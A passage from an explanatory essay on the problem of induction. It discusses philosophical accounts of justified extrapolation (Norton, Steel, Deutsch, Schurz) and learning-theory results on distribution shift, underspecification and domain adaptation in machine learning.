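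Ebtekar and colleagues, including Hutter, concede that people can describe any preference as a preference for simplicity, but they defend universal induction on other grounds. They measure program length relative to everything a learner has access to, such as its stored data, its software and the internet. They prove that a rival can do substantially better only if its code contains information about the unseen data that the learner lacked, and that no short program can create such information. The learner is therefore close to the best that anyone in its position could be, although they acknowledge that its predictions may still be inaccurate.

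This is a respectable defence of the method, and it explains why we needn't worry about rivals that succeed by luck. It does not solve Goodman's riddle, because the same theorem covers someone who starts from a different position, with books and instruments that all use "grue". It does give us a reason to bring as much background knowledge as possible to a new case.

### Models that tie on ordinary tests

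A similar problem arises in practice with trained models. D'Amour, Heller, Moldovan and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a method of building models *underspecified* if it can return many models that perform equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Testing on such data cannot distinguish these models, even though they may behave differently on data from other distributions.

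One of their illustrations is the start of an epidemic. In the standard model, early growth depends only on the rate at which an infected person infects others minus the rate at which people recover. Suppose cases grow by about 20 per cent a day. People might be infectious for 5 days and infect 0.4 others per day, or be infectious for 20 days and infect 0.25 others per day. The difference between the two rates is 0.2 in both cases, so the early case counts look the same. If nobody intervenes, about 15 per cent of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 48 per cent in the second.

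For their main image experiment, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial strengths of the network's connections and the order of the training images. On ordinary test images, the copies averaged about 76 per cent correct, with a standard deviation of roughly a tenth of a percentage point. The researchers then ran *stress tests*, which check a model under deliberately changed conditions. When they pixelated the images, average accuracy fell to about 20 per cent and the standard deviation rose to more than two points. Similarly, classifiers of eye disease that agreed on photographs from familiar cameras differed more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data.

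*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) had already reported a more dramatic case in language. The researchers trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, again varying only the seed. All the copies scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on the ordinary test. The researchers then tested them on cases such as "the doctor visited the lawyer", which does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on these ranged from 0 to 66 per cent. Since the copies differed only in their seed, the training data had not determined how they would handle such sentences.

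These results are much milder than the no-free-lunch theorem would imply if all rules were equally likely. The 50 image classifiers all did badly on pixelated images, and on brightened ones they differed only slightly more than on the ordinary test. So their behaviour was mostly due to their shared bias, and the rest was due to chance. Broader training also helped. D'Amour and colleagues tested 30 larger models first trained on some 300 million other images, and these got about 55 per cent of the pixelated images right, with a standard deviation below one percentage point.

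*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2021) limits the finding in another way. It compared many models and found that those with higher accuracy on ordinary tests usually had higher accuracy under changed conditions too, though the relation was weak for some kinds of change. An ordinary test therefore helps to compare models whose scores differ clearly, but it cannot rank models that tie. For those, D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests designed around the intended use. Each stress test adds observations from outside the original data and so eliminates some of the rival rules, but only for the changes someone thought to test.

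## What philosophers say can justify an extrapolation

A stress test covers only the changes that someone thought to try, and sometimes nobody can run a test because the new conditions do not exist yet. A forecaster then needs another reason to prefer one of the rules that fit the data. Philosophers have looked for such reasons in facts about the subject matter, knowledge of mechanisms, good explanations and the track records of prediction methods.

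### Facts about the subject

Most replies to Hume propose a general rule of induction and then try to justify it. The simplest rule, "some As are B, so all As are B", is unreliable. *The Problem of Induction* points out that someone who has been under 40 on every birthday so far has no reason to expect to be under 40 on the next. John Stuart Mill asked in the nineteenth century why a single instance is sometimes enough to support a general conclusion, while in other cases thousands of instances provide little support.

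John Norton, a philosopher of physics, argues that what justifies an extrapolation depends on its subject. Chemists who find that a few samples of bismuth melt at 271°C can conclude that all bismuth does, because samples of a chemical element generally share their physical properties. A few samples of wax would not support a similar conclusion, because "wax" covers many different mixtures. Norton says "generally" because there are exceptions, such as sulphur, which has several forms with different melting points. Even the inference about bismuth therefore carries some risk.

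This is the *material theory of induction*. Norton, in *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, uses it to argue that Hume's problem does not arise:

1. The problem concerns universal rules of induction. To justify such a rule, one must use either the rule itself, which is circular, or a second rule, which needs a third, and so on.
2. No universal rule of induction exists. Particular facts about the subject justify each inductive inference.
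3. There is therefore no rule for Hume's argument to attack.

But the facts that justify an induction need justification too. Chemists learned by induction that the elements are uniform, and that induction must have relied on further facts. The philosopher John Worrall objected that "the accreditational buck has to stop somewhere". Thomas Kelly imagined a person about to make her first inductive inference. She knows only the particular things she has observed, but the inference requires a more general fact, which she could have learned only through an earlier induction.

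Norton replies that she can assume the general fact provisionally and look for evidence for it afterwards. If she finds none, she must withdraw both the assumption and the conclusion. He also denies that each justification must rest on a more general fact than the last. Physicists reject every design for a perpetual motion machine because energy is conserved. Hermann von Helmholtz explained the grounds for this law in a lecture in the winter of 1862–63, using the examples of falling weights, steam engines, chemical reactions and batteries. In each case, a capacity for work that disappeared in one form turned up in another. Those findings rested on experiments such as James Joule's measurements of how much heat a given amount of work produces. Later theories of electricity and relativity supported the law and also drew support from it.

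Norton accepts that such a network contains circles, but he thinks a critic must show that a particular circle is harmful. Wesley Salmon described a harmful one, in which a crystal gazer, asked whether crystal gazing will work, looks into his crystal ball and reports that it will. Any method could pass this test. The circles in physics are different because experiments can contradict them. For example, an engine that produced more energy than it consumed would have undermined the whole network.

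Norton's account explains well enough how a mature science supports its claims, but it would not satisfy someone who doubted all of them at once. Elliott Sober, who proposed a similar view in 1988, argued that observations support a hypothesis only in combination with a background theory. He drew the sceptical conclusion that present observations alone never justify a belief about anything beyond them. Norton replies that Sober was still assuming a hierarchy of justifications.

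Forecasters have a more practical difficulty, because a fact may support their extrapolation without their being in a position to know it. Ruth Weintraub objected that someone who had no idea whether bismuth was an element could not justifiably conclude that all of it melts at 271°C. Norton agrees, but blames that person's beliefs and not the logic, which is all that his theory covers. Skeels, in *A Tale of Two Nortons*, describes the theory as ending the regress in facts because facts, unlike beliefs, need no justification, but forecasters have only their beliefs about the facts.

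Under the material theory, a prediction can extend as far as the relevant fact holds, which can be very far. Physicists can confidently predict that a perpetual motion machine will fail even if its design is unlike anything anyone has built. The baker from earlier has no comparable fact about ovens at 260 degrees, though the chemistry of dough might provide one.

*The Facts of the Matter*, a discussion of Norton's theory, adds that the main disputes about induction concern its proper standards and aims, and that material facts do not settle these disputes. Two people may agree on everything known about an unfamiliar mushroom and still disagree about how much evidence they need before eating it.

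### Knowledge of mechanisms

Khosrowi distinguishes two meanings of "extrapolation": extending a trend beyond the data, and carrying a claim from one domain to another. Toxicologists often test whether a chemical causes cancer by giving it to rats and mice. These tests can involve both kinds of extrapolation, because researchers give the animals high doses and draw conclusions about people exposed to low ones.

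Even rats and mice do not always give the same results in cancer tests. A report from the US National Academies notes that for weak carcinogens the highest possible rate of agreement between two species may be only about 80 per cent. It also cites a suggestion that results in rodents probably match those in humans no better than results in rats match those in mice. It recommends studying how the chemicals cause cancer, which can show that an animal result is irrelevant to humans. For example, some chemicals cause kidney tumours in male rats by binding to a protein that those rats produce in large amounts. Humans do not produce this protein, so these tumours are not evidence of a danger to people.

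In *Across the Boundaries* (2008), the philosopher Daniel Steel examined extrapolation from one population to another, such as using tests on rats to predict how a chemical affects humans. In a passage that Trott quotes in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Steel observes that extrapolation would be easy if the two populations were perfectly alike, but that they almost certainly differ in ways that affect the causal relationship. Researchers must therefore check that humans resemble rats in the relevant respects. To do that, they seem to need to know already how the chemical acts in humans, which would make the rat tests unnecessary. Steel called this problem the *extrapolator's circle*.

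His solution is *comparative process tracing*. Researchers first work out the mechanism in the animal, then compare it with the human mechanism only at the steps where the two are likely to differ. An early difference can affect the outcome only by changing a later step, so if a later step looks the same in both species, researchers can often skip the steps before it.

Steel's main example is aflatoxin B1, a poison from moulds that grow on nuts and grain. Rats develop liver cancer at doses that mice tolerate, so it matters which of them humans resemble. Liver enzymes convert aflatoxin into a reactive compound, an epoxide. Other enzymes can neutralise the epoxide, but any that remains can attach to DNA and cause mutations. A review by Massey, Stewart and colleagues lists the balance between producing and neutralising the epoxide among the factors that make a species susceptible. All three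 species produce the epoxide, but mice neutralise it far more effectively than rats or humans do. Steel concluded that the rat is the better model for humans.

The argument breaks the circle because researchers can make each comparison without first knowing how many people will get cancer. They can study human liver enzymes in the laboratory and measure DNA damage in people who have eaten contaminated food. They then rely on the rats for the rest of the process, from damaged DNA to tumours.

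That last step is still an extrapolation. The argument also requires that aflatoxin has no other route to cancer that bypasses the steps compared, and that researchers know where species tend to differ. They can only have learned this from earlier comparisons, so process tracing depends on induction too. It supports the claim that aflatoxin causes cancer in humans better than it supports any estimate of how many cases a given dose will cause.

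Social policy usually needs such estimates. Suppose that in a trial, a training scheme raises employment by 10 percentage points among people who left school early and by 2 points among everyone else. Half of the participants left school early, so the average effect is 6 points. In a town where only one person in ten left school early, the predicted effect would be 2.8 points, assuming that each group responds as it did in the trial. The town could test that assumption by running its own trial, but this would make the first trial unnecessary.

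Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, argues that economists' recent methods are caught in the extrapolator's circle because they require so much knowledge of the target population that one could work out the effect from that knowledge alone. He also doubts that process tracing will help in typical policy cases. In the training example, a researcher would need to trace how a course leads to a job in a particular town, and there is no laboratory test for this comparable to the enzyme test for aflatoxin.

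EGAP's guide for practitioners, *10 Things You Need to Know About External Validity*, is less strict. A finding has external validity if it holds outside the study that produced it. The guide treats adjusting for the make-up of the population as often reasonable, unless theory gives a specific reason to distrust the adjustment. It prefers experiments that also vary the condition on which the effect is thought to depend. These provide evidence about that condition, though a new town may differ in other ways that the experiments did not vary.

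The philosopher of science Nancy Cartwright has long argued that people carry causal claims to new settings too readily. In *Evidence-Based Policy* (2012), she and Jeremy Hardie point out that a successful trial shows only that a policy worked somewhere. To expect it to work elsewhere, one must know that it can play the same causal role there and that the other conditions it needs are present. One of their examples is a nutrition programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu that advised mothers on feeding their children and gave undernourished children extra food. It appeared to succeed, but a similar programme in Bangladesh had little effect. In many of the Bangladeshi households, men did the shopping and mothers-in-law decided who ate what, so the mothers could not act on the advice.

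"Teach the mother" failed in Bangladesh, but Cartwright and Hardie note that a more abstract description, "teach the person who controls the child's food", might have been right both there and in Tamil Nadu. This is a practical example of Goodman's difficulty. The records from Tamil Nadu supported both descriptions equally well, because the mother usually controlled the food there. Choosing the better description required knowledge of households in Bangladesh.

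Knowledge of a mechanism therefore lets researchers extend a prediction to other populations that share the mechanism, provided they can examine enough of the new population to tell that it does. It helps little with a population that nobody can examine yet.

### Explanations that reach beyond the data

Karl Popper accepted Hume's argument and concluded that science does not use induction. On his account, scientists guess a theory, deduce predictions from it and try to refute it. A theory that survives has not become more probable, but it is better than the ones that failed. The physicist David Deutsch added in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that a guess should also be a good explanation, meaning one that is *hard to vary* because changing its details would spoil its account of the facts.

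Deutsch's example is the seasons. In the Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter grieves while her daughter is with Hades. Habaraduwa (2024) remarks in *Inductive Models for Artificial Intelligence Systems are Insufficient without Good Explanations* that one could replace Demeter with another god, or change the marriage contract that takes her daughter away, and the story would work as well as before. The modern explanation, that the Earth's axis is tilted, cannot be changed this way and still work as well. Someone who had never left Europe could also have used it to work out that Australia has summer in January. Deutsch uses the term *reach* for an explanation's ability to account for cases beyond those that prompted it.

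Habaraduwa applies the idea to machine learning. He argues that programs that fit patterns to data can generalise within the distribution they learned from, while good explanations extrapolate to other distributions. Astronomers can predict that our Sun will die, though nobody has seen it happen. General relativity predicted black holes before anyone had observed one. He concludes that better pattern-fitting will not be enough for artificial intelligence, and that researchers should look for models that explain.

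Habaraduwa's contrast between curve-fitting and explanation is too sharp. His example of curve-fitting is Carl Friedrich Gauss's prediction of where astronomers would find the asteroid Ceres again after they lost sight of it in 1801, and he sets it against Johannes Kepler's explanation of planetary motion. But Gauss fitted an orbit of the form that Kepler's laws prescribe, with six adjustable numbers, to 22 observations, and his prediction succeeded because that form was right. Kepler's laws also describe how planets move but don't explain why. A pattern can therefore hold well beyond the data if its form is right. Learned models don't always fail outside their distribution either. The image classifiers that D'Amour and colleagues tested on pixelated images lost much of their accuracy but still did far better than guessing.

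Explanations can also fail beyond the range in which people tested them. Astronomers explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by supposing that an unseen planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 they found Neptune close to the predicted place. When Mercury's orbit also turned out to be irregular, the same reasoning led them to expect a planet even closer to the Sun. There was none, and general relativity eventually explained the irregularity. Newton's theory of gravity failed for Mercury even though it was very hard to vary and had successfully predicted Neptune's position.

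Popper's followers would say that this is how science should work, since Mercury helped to refute Newton. That is a good account of how people learn from a failed extrapolation, but it doesn't help them decide which theory to trust beforehand. Salmon argued in 1981 that Popper had left science unable to make rational predictions, and Norton agrees. Many theories have survived every test so far, including some in which gravity stops tomorrow. If past survival is no guide to future success, an engineer designing a bridge has no reason to choose one of these theories over another. Popper replied that it is rational to act on the best-tested theory because there is nothing better to act on, but he admitted that this is no reason to expect success.

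In *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), Deutsch considers a theory of gravity with an added exception, under which one particular person who jumps off a tower will float. He rejects it because the exception is unexplained and spoils an explanation that was good without it. He would reject grue for the same reason.

Most people would agree with his choice. But the lack of an explanation for the exception is a reason to expect the jumper to fall only if explanations without such exceptions tend to hold. We could learn that only from experience, by noting that such explanations have held so far and expecting them to continue to. The explanation-first view therefore relies on induction after all. Someone can avoid this by giving up the claim that the prediction is justified, as Popper did, but then the view doesn't explain what justifies an extrapolation.

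Norton has a further objection to any rule of trusting the best explanation. Philosophers disagree about what counts as an explanation and how to rank explanations, and scientists often explain things with simplifications they know to be false. Still, a good explanation has a practical advantage over a bare record of past cases, because it describes what the outcome depends on. The astronomer who predicts the Sun's death knows that the prediction depends on the Sun's supply of hydrogen, and so knows what to measure.

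### Track records

In 1938, Hans Reichenbach also accepted that nobody can prove that induction will work. He compared our position to that of a doctor who does not know whether an operation will save a patient but knows that nothing else could. Suppose we want to know how often some event occurs in the long run. If its frequency settles to a fixed value, we will eventually get close to that value if we keep predicting the frequency observed so far. If the frequency never settles, there is no long-run value for any method to find.

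Other rules would also succeed eventually, and a genuine clairvoyant might succeed sooner. Reichenbach answered that we would still need induction to check the clairvoyant's record. Gerhard Schurz developed this reply into his own argument, most fully in *Hume's Problem Solved* (2019). He applies induction to methods of prediction instead of events, and calls this *meta-induction*.

The meta-inductivist keeps a score for every method whose predictions she can see, whether it belongs to a statistician or a crystal gazer. Each prediction earns between 0 and 1 point. Her forecast is a weighted average of theirs, and a method's weight grows exponentially with its total score. Spelda and Stritecky's *Human Induction in Machine Learning* describes a version in which a method with s points after n rounds has the weight e^(ηs), where η = √(8 ln m/(n + 1)) and m is the number of methods.

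A theorem from computer science shows that, after n rounds with m methods, her average score per round is at most 1.78 × √(ln m/n) below that of the best method. With ten methods, the gap is at most 0.27 points after 100 rounds and 0.027 after 10,000. The theorem requires a scoring rule under which an averaged forecast scores at least as high as the separate forecasts do on average. It assumes nothing about the events, which may follow any pattern or none, so the argument does not presuppose that the future will resemble the past.

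Schurz then observes that ordinary induction has so far predicted much better than crystal balls, so meta-induction currently favours it. He concludes that we are justified in using ordinary induction, and that the argument is not circular because the theorem justifies meta-induction separately.

*The Problem of Induction* reports that Sterkenburg objected to the last step. The theorem supports following the weighted average, which matches ordinary induction only while ordinary induction has nearly all the weight. Another method might start doing better tomorrow, so the argument justifies trusting ordinary induction for the next prediction at most, and only if its lead so far is large enough. Critics have also asked what happens when the number of methods is infinite or keeps growing, since Schurz originally proved his results for a fixed, finite set.

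The theorem also guarantees very little about the first predictions after conditions change. Suppose that after 100 rounds one of two methods has 80 points and the other has 60. The first then has about 99 per cent of the weight. If conditions change so that the first scores nothing and the second scores a full point every round, the second needs 20 rounds to catch up. Ten rounds after the change, the first still has about 90 per cent of the weight. This is consistent with the theorem, which compares long-run averages. If every available method fails under the new conditions, the theorem guarantees only that the meta-inductivist will do about as badly as the best of them.

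Spelda and Stritecky apply Schurz's argument to machine learning. They point out that using a trained model involves two inductions. The model generalises from its training data to new cases, and its users infer that the new conditions will be enough like those in which they tested it. If the users are wrong, the test score no longer indicates how well the model will perform. They argue that nobody can show the users' inference to be reliable without circular reasoning. This applies even to algorithms that search for relations that hold across several environments, because their users must assume that the next environment will vary only in ways already seen.

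On this view, users can justify their choice of methods by track record, choosing those that have done best so far and revising the choice as results come in. Spelda and Stritecky therefore want researchers to publish their methods' successes and failures, as they already do in public rankings of test scores. They acknowledge that records of how models perform in actual use are harder to obtain.

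They then consider two situations in which this justification weakens. In the first, researchers cannot find out the truth about the new cases. Astronomers picture distant objects by combining signals from radio telescopes on different continents, but they have so little data that many images fit it. In one technique, a program learns from other pictures what small patches of an image usually look like, then chooses an image that fits the signals and is made up of plausible patches. Nobody can travel to the object to check the result. Researchers who reconstruct ancient climates from ice cores and tree rings similarly rely on the assumption that geological processes worked then as they do now.

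In the second situation, the truth is accessible but unstable because an adversary is trying to make the model fail. For example, a spammer studies a filter and changes his messages to get past it. The filter's track record comes from messages written before he adapted.

Spelda and Stritecky maintain that meta-induction remains optimal in both situations, though its losses may grow for a while when results arrive late. This is formally correct but of little help where results never arrive, because a method can be scored only when someone checks its predictions. The astronomers can score their program on simulated objects or familiar pictures, but then they assume that these resemble the distant object. Spelda and Stritecky concede that the justification rests on "our acquaintance with the present". A track record therefore supports a prediction about new cases only to the extent that it already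 includes similar cases.

### Robustness

The astronomers could repeat their reconstruction with a program that had learned from different pictures. If the same image appeared each time, it would not depend on the choice of pictures. Philosophers of science call a result *robust* when it stays the same under such changes. The biologist Richard Levins proposed in 1966 that if several models with different simplifications lead to the same conclusion, the conclusion probably does not depend on any one simplification. Steven Orzack and Sober replied in 1993 that the models may agree because they share a false assumption. For example, fifty copies of an image classifier can all mislabel the same pixelated photograph.

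Machine learning researchers usually use "robustness" in a different sense. In *Beyond Generalization*, Timo Freiesleben and Thomas Grote (2023) define it as the relative stability of one thing, the target, under specific interventions on another, the modifier. For example, the target might be the accuracy of a program that diagnoses eye disease, and the modifier might be the type of camera. Anyone who claims that the program is robust must then say which cameras the claim covers and how large a drop in accuracy is tolerable.

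They distinguish robustness from ordinary generalisation, which is good performance on new cases from the same distribution. A program may generalise well to new patients photographed with the old camera and fail with a new one. A program that guesses at random without using the photograph is perfectly robust to a change of camera, because its accuracy stays equally poor. Robustness is therefore worth having only in a program that already performs well. The definition also makes it harder to claim robustness in general. Evidence that accuracy survives a change of camera is no evidence that it will survive a change in the patients' ages, and neither result shows how the program will perform on a disease that was absent from the training data.

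## What learning theory can guarantee when the distribution changes

Learning theory, the mathematical study of learning from data, offers one way to specify exactly which changes leave a prediction accurate. Its theorems state how accurate a learned rule will be, how many observations that accuracy requires, and what must stay the same. The best-known theorem assumes that the distribution does not change at all.

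### The classical guarantee

Suppose a learner tries bowls of oatmeal, as in the earlier example, and discards every candidate rule that misjudges one, and suppose the true rule is among the candidates. Call a rule's *error* the probability that it misjudges a bowl drawn at random from the distribution. How many bowls must the learner try to be 95 per cent sure that every surviving rule has an error of at most 10 per cent?

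A rule with an error above 0.1 gets each bowl right with a probability below 0.9. The probability that it gets all m independent bowls right is therefore below 0.9^m, which is less than e^(−0.1m). With M candidate rules, the probability that at least one such rule gets every bowl right is less than M × e^(−0.1m). This bound equals 0.05 when m = 10 × (ln M + ln 20). The eight rules that use at most one feature therefore require 51 bowls, and the full set of 256 rules requires 86.

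The second figure is compatible with the no-free-lunch theorem, even though a learner that allows all 256 rules has no bias. The guarantee concerns error over bowls as they turn up, whereas Wolpert counted only errors on kinds that the learner had never tried. After 86 bowls, the surviving rules can still disagree completely about any kind that has not turned up, but those kinds very probably make up at most 10 per cent of bowls in total.

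Many classes contain infinitely many rules, such as "tasty if hotter than t" for every temperature t. Counting the rules is then no use, but m bowls at different temperatures can be split by a threshold in only m + 1 ways. A class's *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the largest number of cases that its rules can label in every possible way. For thresholds it is one, since no threshold makes the cooler of two bowls tasty and the hotter one not. In the form that Aaronson and colleagues give for the classical theorem, which Blumer and colleagues proved in 1989, it is enough to have

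m = C × (d/ε) × log(1/(δε))

observations, where d is the VC dimension, ε the highest acceptable error, δ the acceptable probability of failure and C a constant. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in the class that fits all these observations has an error of at most ε.

This holds for any distribution, provided it is the same in training and in use. The proof works because a rule that will often be wrong in use is then also often wrong in training, so the training data will probably include cases it gets wrong. Suppose the first 86 bowls were all dull and the kitchen then switches to bright ones. A rule that is right about dull bowls and wrong about bright ones would fit all the training data but be wrong about every bowl after the switch.

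### Can we tell whether the theorem applies?

Gilbert Harman and Sanjeev Kulkarni argued in 2012 that results of this kind answer a practical problem of induction. They held that choosing the rule with the best record is reliable when the class of rules has a finite VC dimension. In *A statistical learning approach to a problem of induction*, Zhao (2018) objected that no general procedure can determine whether a class meets this condition.

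The number of adjustable quantities in a rule is not a reliable guide to whether its class has a finite VC dimension. Rules based on a sine wave have an infinite VC dimension even if only the frequency can vary, because some frequency will put any number of suitably placed points above or below the curve in any chosen pattern. Zhao contrasts these with polynomials "with arbitrarily high degrees", but polynomials have a finite dimension only if their degree is capped in advance. No procedure can determine for every class of rules whether the dimension is finite. The proof matches each computer program with a class whose dimension is finite exactly when the program halts on only finitely many inputs, which no procedure can determine for every program. Even a procedure that could change its answer a finite number of times before settling would fail for some classes.

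The proof covers arbitrary classes definable in arithmetic, but people who build a learner choose its class and can pick one with a known dimension. Aaronson and colleagues cite a formula that bounds the dimension of any network whose units compute piecewise polynomials, as the units in most common designs do. Zhao replies that judging case by case still requires knowing which cases are the good ones, but concedes at the end that a piecemeal solution may work.

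Aaronson and colleagues point out that a modern network's dimension, though finite, is typically far too large relative to the amount of training data for the theorem to explain why the network does well even on familiar kinds of cases. A learner's designer can choose the class of rules but usually cannot control whether the distribution will stay the same.

### When the new cases were rare in training

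The guarantee can be extended to some changes of distribution. This requires a quantity called the *weight ratio*, which Ben-David, Shalev-Shwartz and Urner introduced in *Domain adaptation* (2012). It is the lowest value (strictly, the infimum, or greatest lower bound) of a set's probability in training divided by its probability in use, across all sets of cases that have a probability of at least ε in use.

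Suppose a program learns to diagnose eye disease from photographs, 2 per cent of which came from a new type of camera. The clinic then replaces all its old cameras with the new type. Any set of new-camera photographs is 50 times as probable in use as it was in training, so the weight ratio is 0.02.

The photographs that the program gets wrong are one such set. If it will be wrong about at least 10 per cent of photographs in use, it must be wrong about at least 0.02 × 10 per cent = 0.2 per cent of those in the training distribution. So an error below 0.2 per cent on the training distribution guarantees an error below 10 per cent in use. An error of 2 per cent on the training distribution would guarantee nothing, because the program could be wrong about every photograph from the new camera. The classical proof still works with 0.2 per cent in place of 10 per cent, but the number of bowls needed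 for the eight simple rules rises from 51 to 2,538.

If the new camera supplied none of the training photographs, the weight ratio is zero and this guarantee disappears. Aaronson and colleagues acknowledge that this happens in most of the cases people care about. The definition ignores sets with a probability below ε, the error we can accept, so that a rare novelty does not remove the guarantee. If the new camera will supply only 5 per cent of the photographs in use, the ratio is still about 0.53 when we can accept an error of 10 per cent, but it is zero when we can accept no more than 5 per cent.

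When the weight ratio is positive, a learner can also weight each observation by how many times more probable it is in use than in training. In the camera example, this means ignoring the old photographs and counting each new one 50 times. But a learner with 1,000 photographs then depends entirely on the 20 or so from the new camera. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) notes that estimates made this way vary widely from sample to sample, and that the method cannot be used when the training data do not cover the new cases, as is typical when the data have many features.

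### A bound with a term that nobody can check

The weight ratio considers every possible set of cases, including sets on which the learner could never make a mistake. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound that considers only the mistakes its rules can make. For every rule h in the class,

error of h in use ≤ error of h in training + gap + λ.

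The *gap* measures how much the two distributions differ, relative to the class of rules. For any two rules in the class, the rate at which they disagree may change between training and use. The gap is the largest such change for any pair.

λ (lambda) is the smallest total error that any single rule achieves when we add its error in training to its error in use. It is small if one rule in the class suits both distributions. The spam filter is one of their examples. A filter that learned from some people's email can work for a new user, whose messages have a different distribution, if users broadly agree about what counts as spam.

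To see why the bound holds, suppose our rule h has an error of 3 per cent in training and the gap is 5 per cent. Suppose also that the best joint rule has errors of 1 per cent in training and 2 per cent in use, so λ, their sum, is 3 per cent.

1. The two rules can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so in training they disagree on at most 3 + 1 = 4 per cent of cases.
2. In use they disagree on at most 4 + 5 = 9 per cent.
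3. Where they agree, h is wrong only if the best joint rule is, so its error in use is at most 9 + 2 = 11 per cent.

This is the sum of the three terms, 3 + 5 + 3.

Researchers can estimate the gap without knowing any of the new answers, by testing how well a program can tell old cases from new ones. Correcting this estimate for chance adds 4 × √((2d ln(2m) + ln(2/δ))/m) to the bound for two samples of m cases each. With a VC dimension d of only 10, a δ of 0.05 and 10,000 cases in each sample, the correction is about 57 percentage points. With a million cases in each, it is still about 7. The bound is therefore more useful for explaining what success depends on than for calculating an error rate.

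The gap is also too strict, as the earlier cat-and-dog classifier shows. The correct rule and the rule that swaps the labels when the corner pixel is yellow agree on every training photograph, where the pixel is red, and disagree on every new one where it is yellow. If the class contains both rules, the gap is 100 per cent and the bound allows any error rate, even though only one pixel has changed.

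λ is harder to deal with, because we would have to know right answers for some of the new cases to estimate it. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues assume that it is small. A companion paper, by Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, asked whether a cleverer algorithm could do without that assumption.

### What no algorithm can do without new answers

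They considered three assumptions: that the gap is small, that λ is small, and that the change is a covariate shift, in which the probability of each answer for a given case stays fixed. The first two together are enough for learning, by the bound above. They proved that covariate shift cannot replace either of the first two.

Their first example puts the old and new cases at alternate points along a line, like odd and even houses on a street. Suppose a lorry collects rubbish from the odd-numbered houses on Mondays and the even-numbered ones on Tuesdays. A learner has records only for odd numbers and must predict the day for even ones, using rules of the form "Tuesday below number t, Monday from t upwards". No house changes its day, so this is a covariate shift. The gap between the old and new distributions is tiny, because any stretch of the street contains nearly equal shares of the odd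 and even houses. The learner finds a rule that fits its records perfectly, "Monday everywhere", and is wrong about every even-numbered house.

Another algorithm would do no better, because the records would be the same on a street where the lorry collects from both sides on Mondays, and any prediction that is right on one street is wrong on the other. In general, for any learner and any number of observations, the answers to the new cases can be assigned so that, with probability at least one half, the learner's error is at least one half. The result would still hold if the missing cases had some very small probability in training, so it doesn't depend on the odd and even houses having no numbers in common.

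A second pair of examples, adapted here to patients, shows that the weighting method from the camera example can backfire. A clinic has treated people of all ages from 0 to 100, equally spread. They responded to a drug up to the age of 70, did not respond between 70 and 90, and responded again above 90. A learner restricted to rules of the form "responds if younger than t" makes the fewest errors with t = 70, which misjudges the oldest 10 per cent. A new clinic treats only people over 90. If its patients respond as the old ones did, the unweighted rule is wrong about all of them, while weighting the records by age leads to t = 100, which is right about all of them. If the new patients do not respond, the unweighted rule is always right and the weighted one always wrong, although the learner has the same information in both cases.

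In the second situation the relation between age and response has changed, so it is not a covariate shift. To prove the theorem without such a change, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues used the alternating points again, as if no patient at one clinic had exactly the same recorded age as a patient at the other. Covariate shift then holds automatically, because it only restricts how the same case behaves in both settings. They point out that this is close to what happens in practice when there are many more possible cases than observations, because the same case is unlikely to occur in both samples. Assuming covariate shift therefore tells us little about cases that never repeat.

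Ben-David and Urner's *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples* shows that the number of observations a learner needs can grow without limit as the number of possible cases grows. This holds even under very strong assumptions about how the two distributions are related, and even when the learner has a small class of rules that includes a perfect one for the new cases. Most of the observations can be new cases without answers, which are usually much cheaper to collect.

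These results apply to learners with no answers from the new distribution. A few answers help, as when the new email user marks some messages as spam. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues analyse a learner that minimises α × (error on new cases) + (1 − α) × (error on old cases). This mixture differs from the error in use by at most (1 − α) × (gap + λ), so if the gap and λ add up to 8 per cent, equal weights limit the difference to 4 per cent. Putting all the weight on the new cases removes the difference, but the learner then relies on only a handful of messages. The best α depends on the size of the two samples and on how far the distributions differ.

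### Rules that use few features

Under the bounds so far, the yellow pixel is a serious change, though most people would ignore it. Aaronson and colleagues looked for a theorem that matches this intuition. They call a rule *k-sparse* if it depends on at most k of the n recorded features, and restrict the learner to such rules.

In one model of Goodman's riddle, a learner predicts whether a stone is green or blue from two features, the time and whether the stone is an emerald or a sapphire. The rule "emeralds are green and sapphires are blue" uses only the type of stone, while the grue rule, which reverses the colours after some date, uses both features. A learner restricted to one feature cannot adopt the grue rule, so observations made before the date are enough for it to learn the ordinary rule.

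Suppose the learned rule and the true rule are both k-sparse, and the learned rule fits about C × ((d + k log n)/ε) × log(1/(δε)) observations, where d is the VC dimension of the rules once the k features have been chosen. The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned rule has an error of at most ε under every distribution that matches the training distribution on the features used by either rule. The other features can change in any way, including to values that never occurred in training.

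The proof relies on the fact that whether the two rules disagree about a case depends only on the features that at least one of them uses. If the distribution of those features has not changed, the rules disagree exactly as often as before, and the classical theorem limits how often that was. The term k log n appears because the learner does not know in advance which features matter. It grows slowly, since doubling the number of recorded features adds only k log 2.

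The training and new distributions have to match on the features of both the correct rule and the learned rule. Suppose the correct label depends only on the animal, but the learned rule swaps the labels when the pixel is yellow. If the pixel is yellow in every new photograph, the learned rule will get them all wrong, even if the mix of animals stays the same. Or suppose that in training every cat sat on a sofa and every dog on grass, and the learner adopted the rule "sofa means cat". If half the animals in the new photographs are on sofas, as before, but cats and dogs are equally likely to be there, the rule's error is 50 per cent, even though the distribution of the one feature it uses has not changed.

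In the sofa example, the distribution of animals on its own has not changed either. Only the combination of animal and place has changed, which is why the theorem requires a match on the features taken together. A forecaster cannot fully check that requirement, because there is no way to look up which features the true rule uses, as one can for a learned rule.

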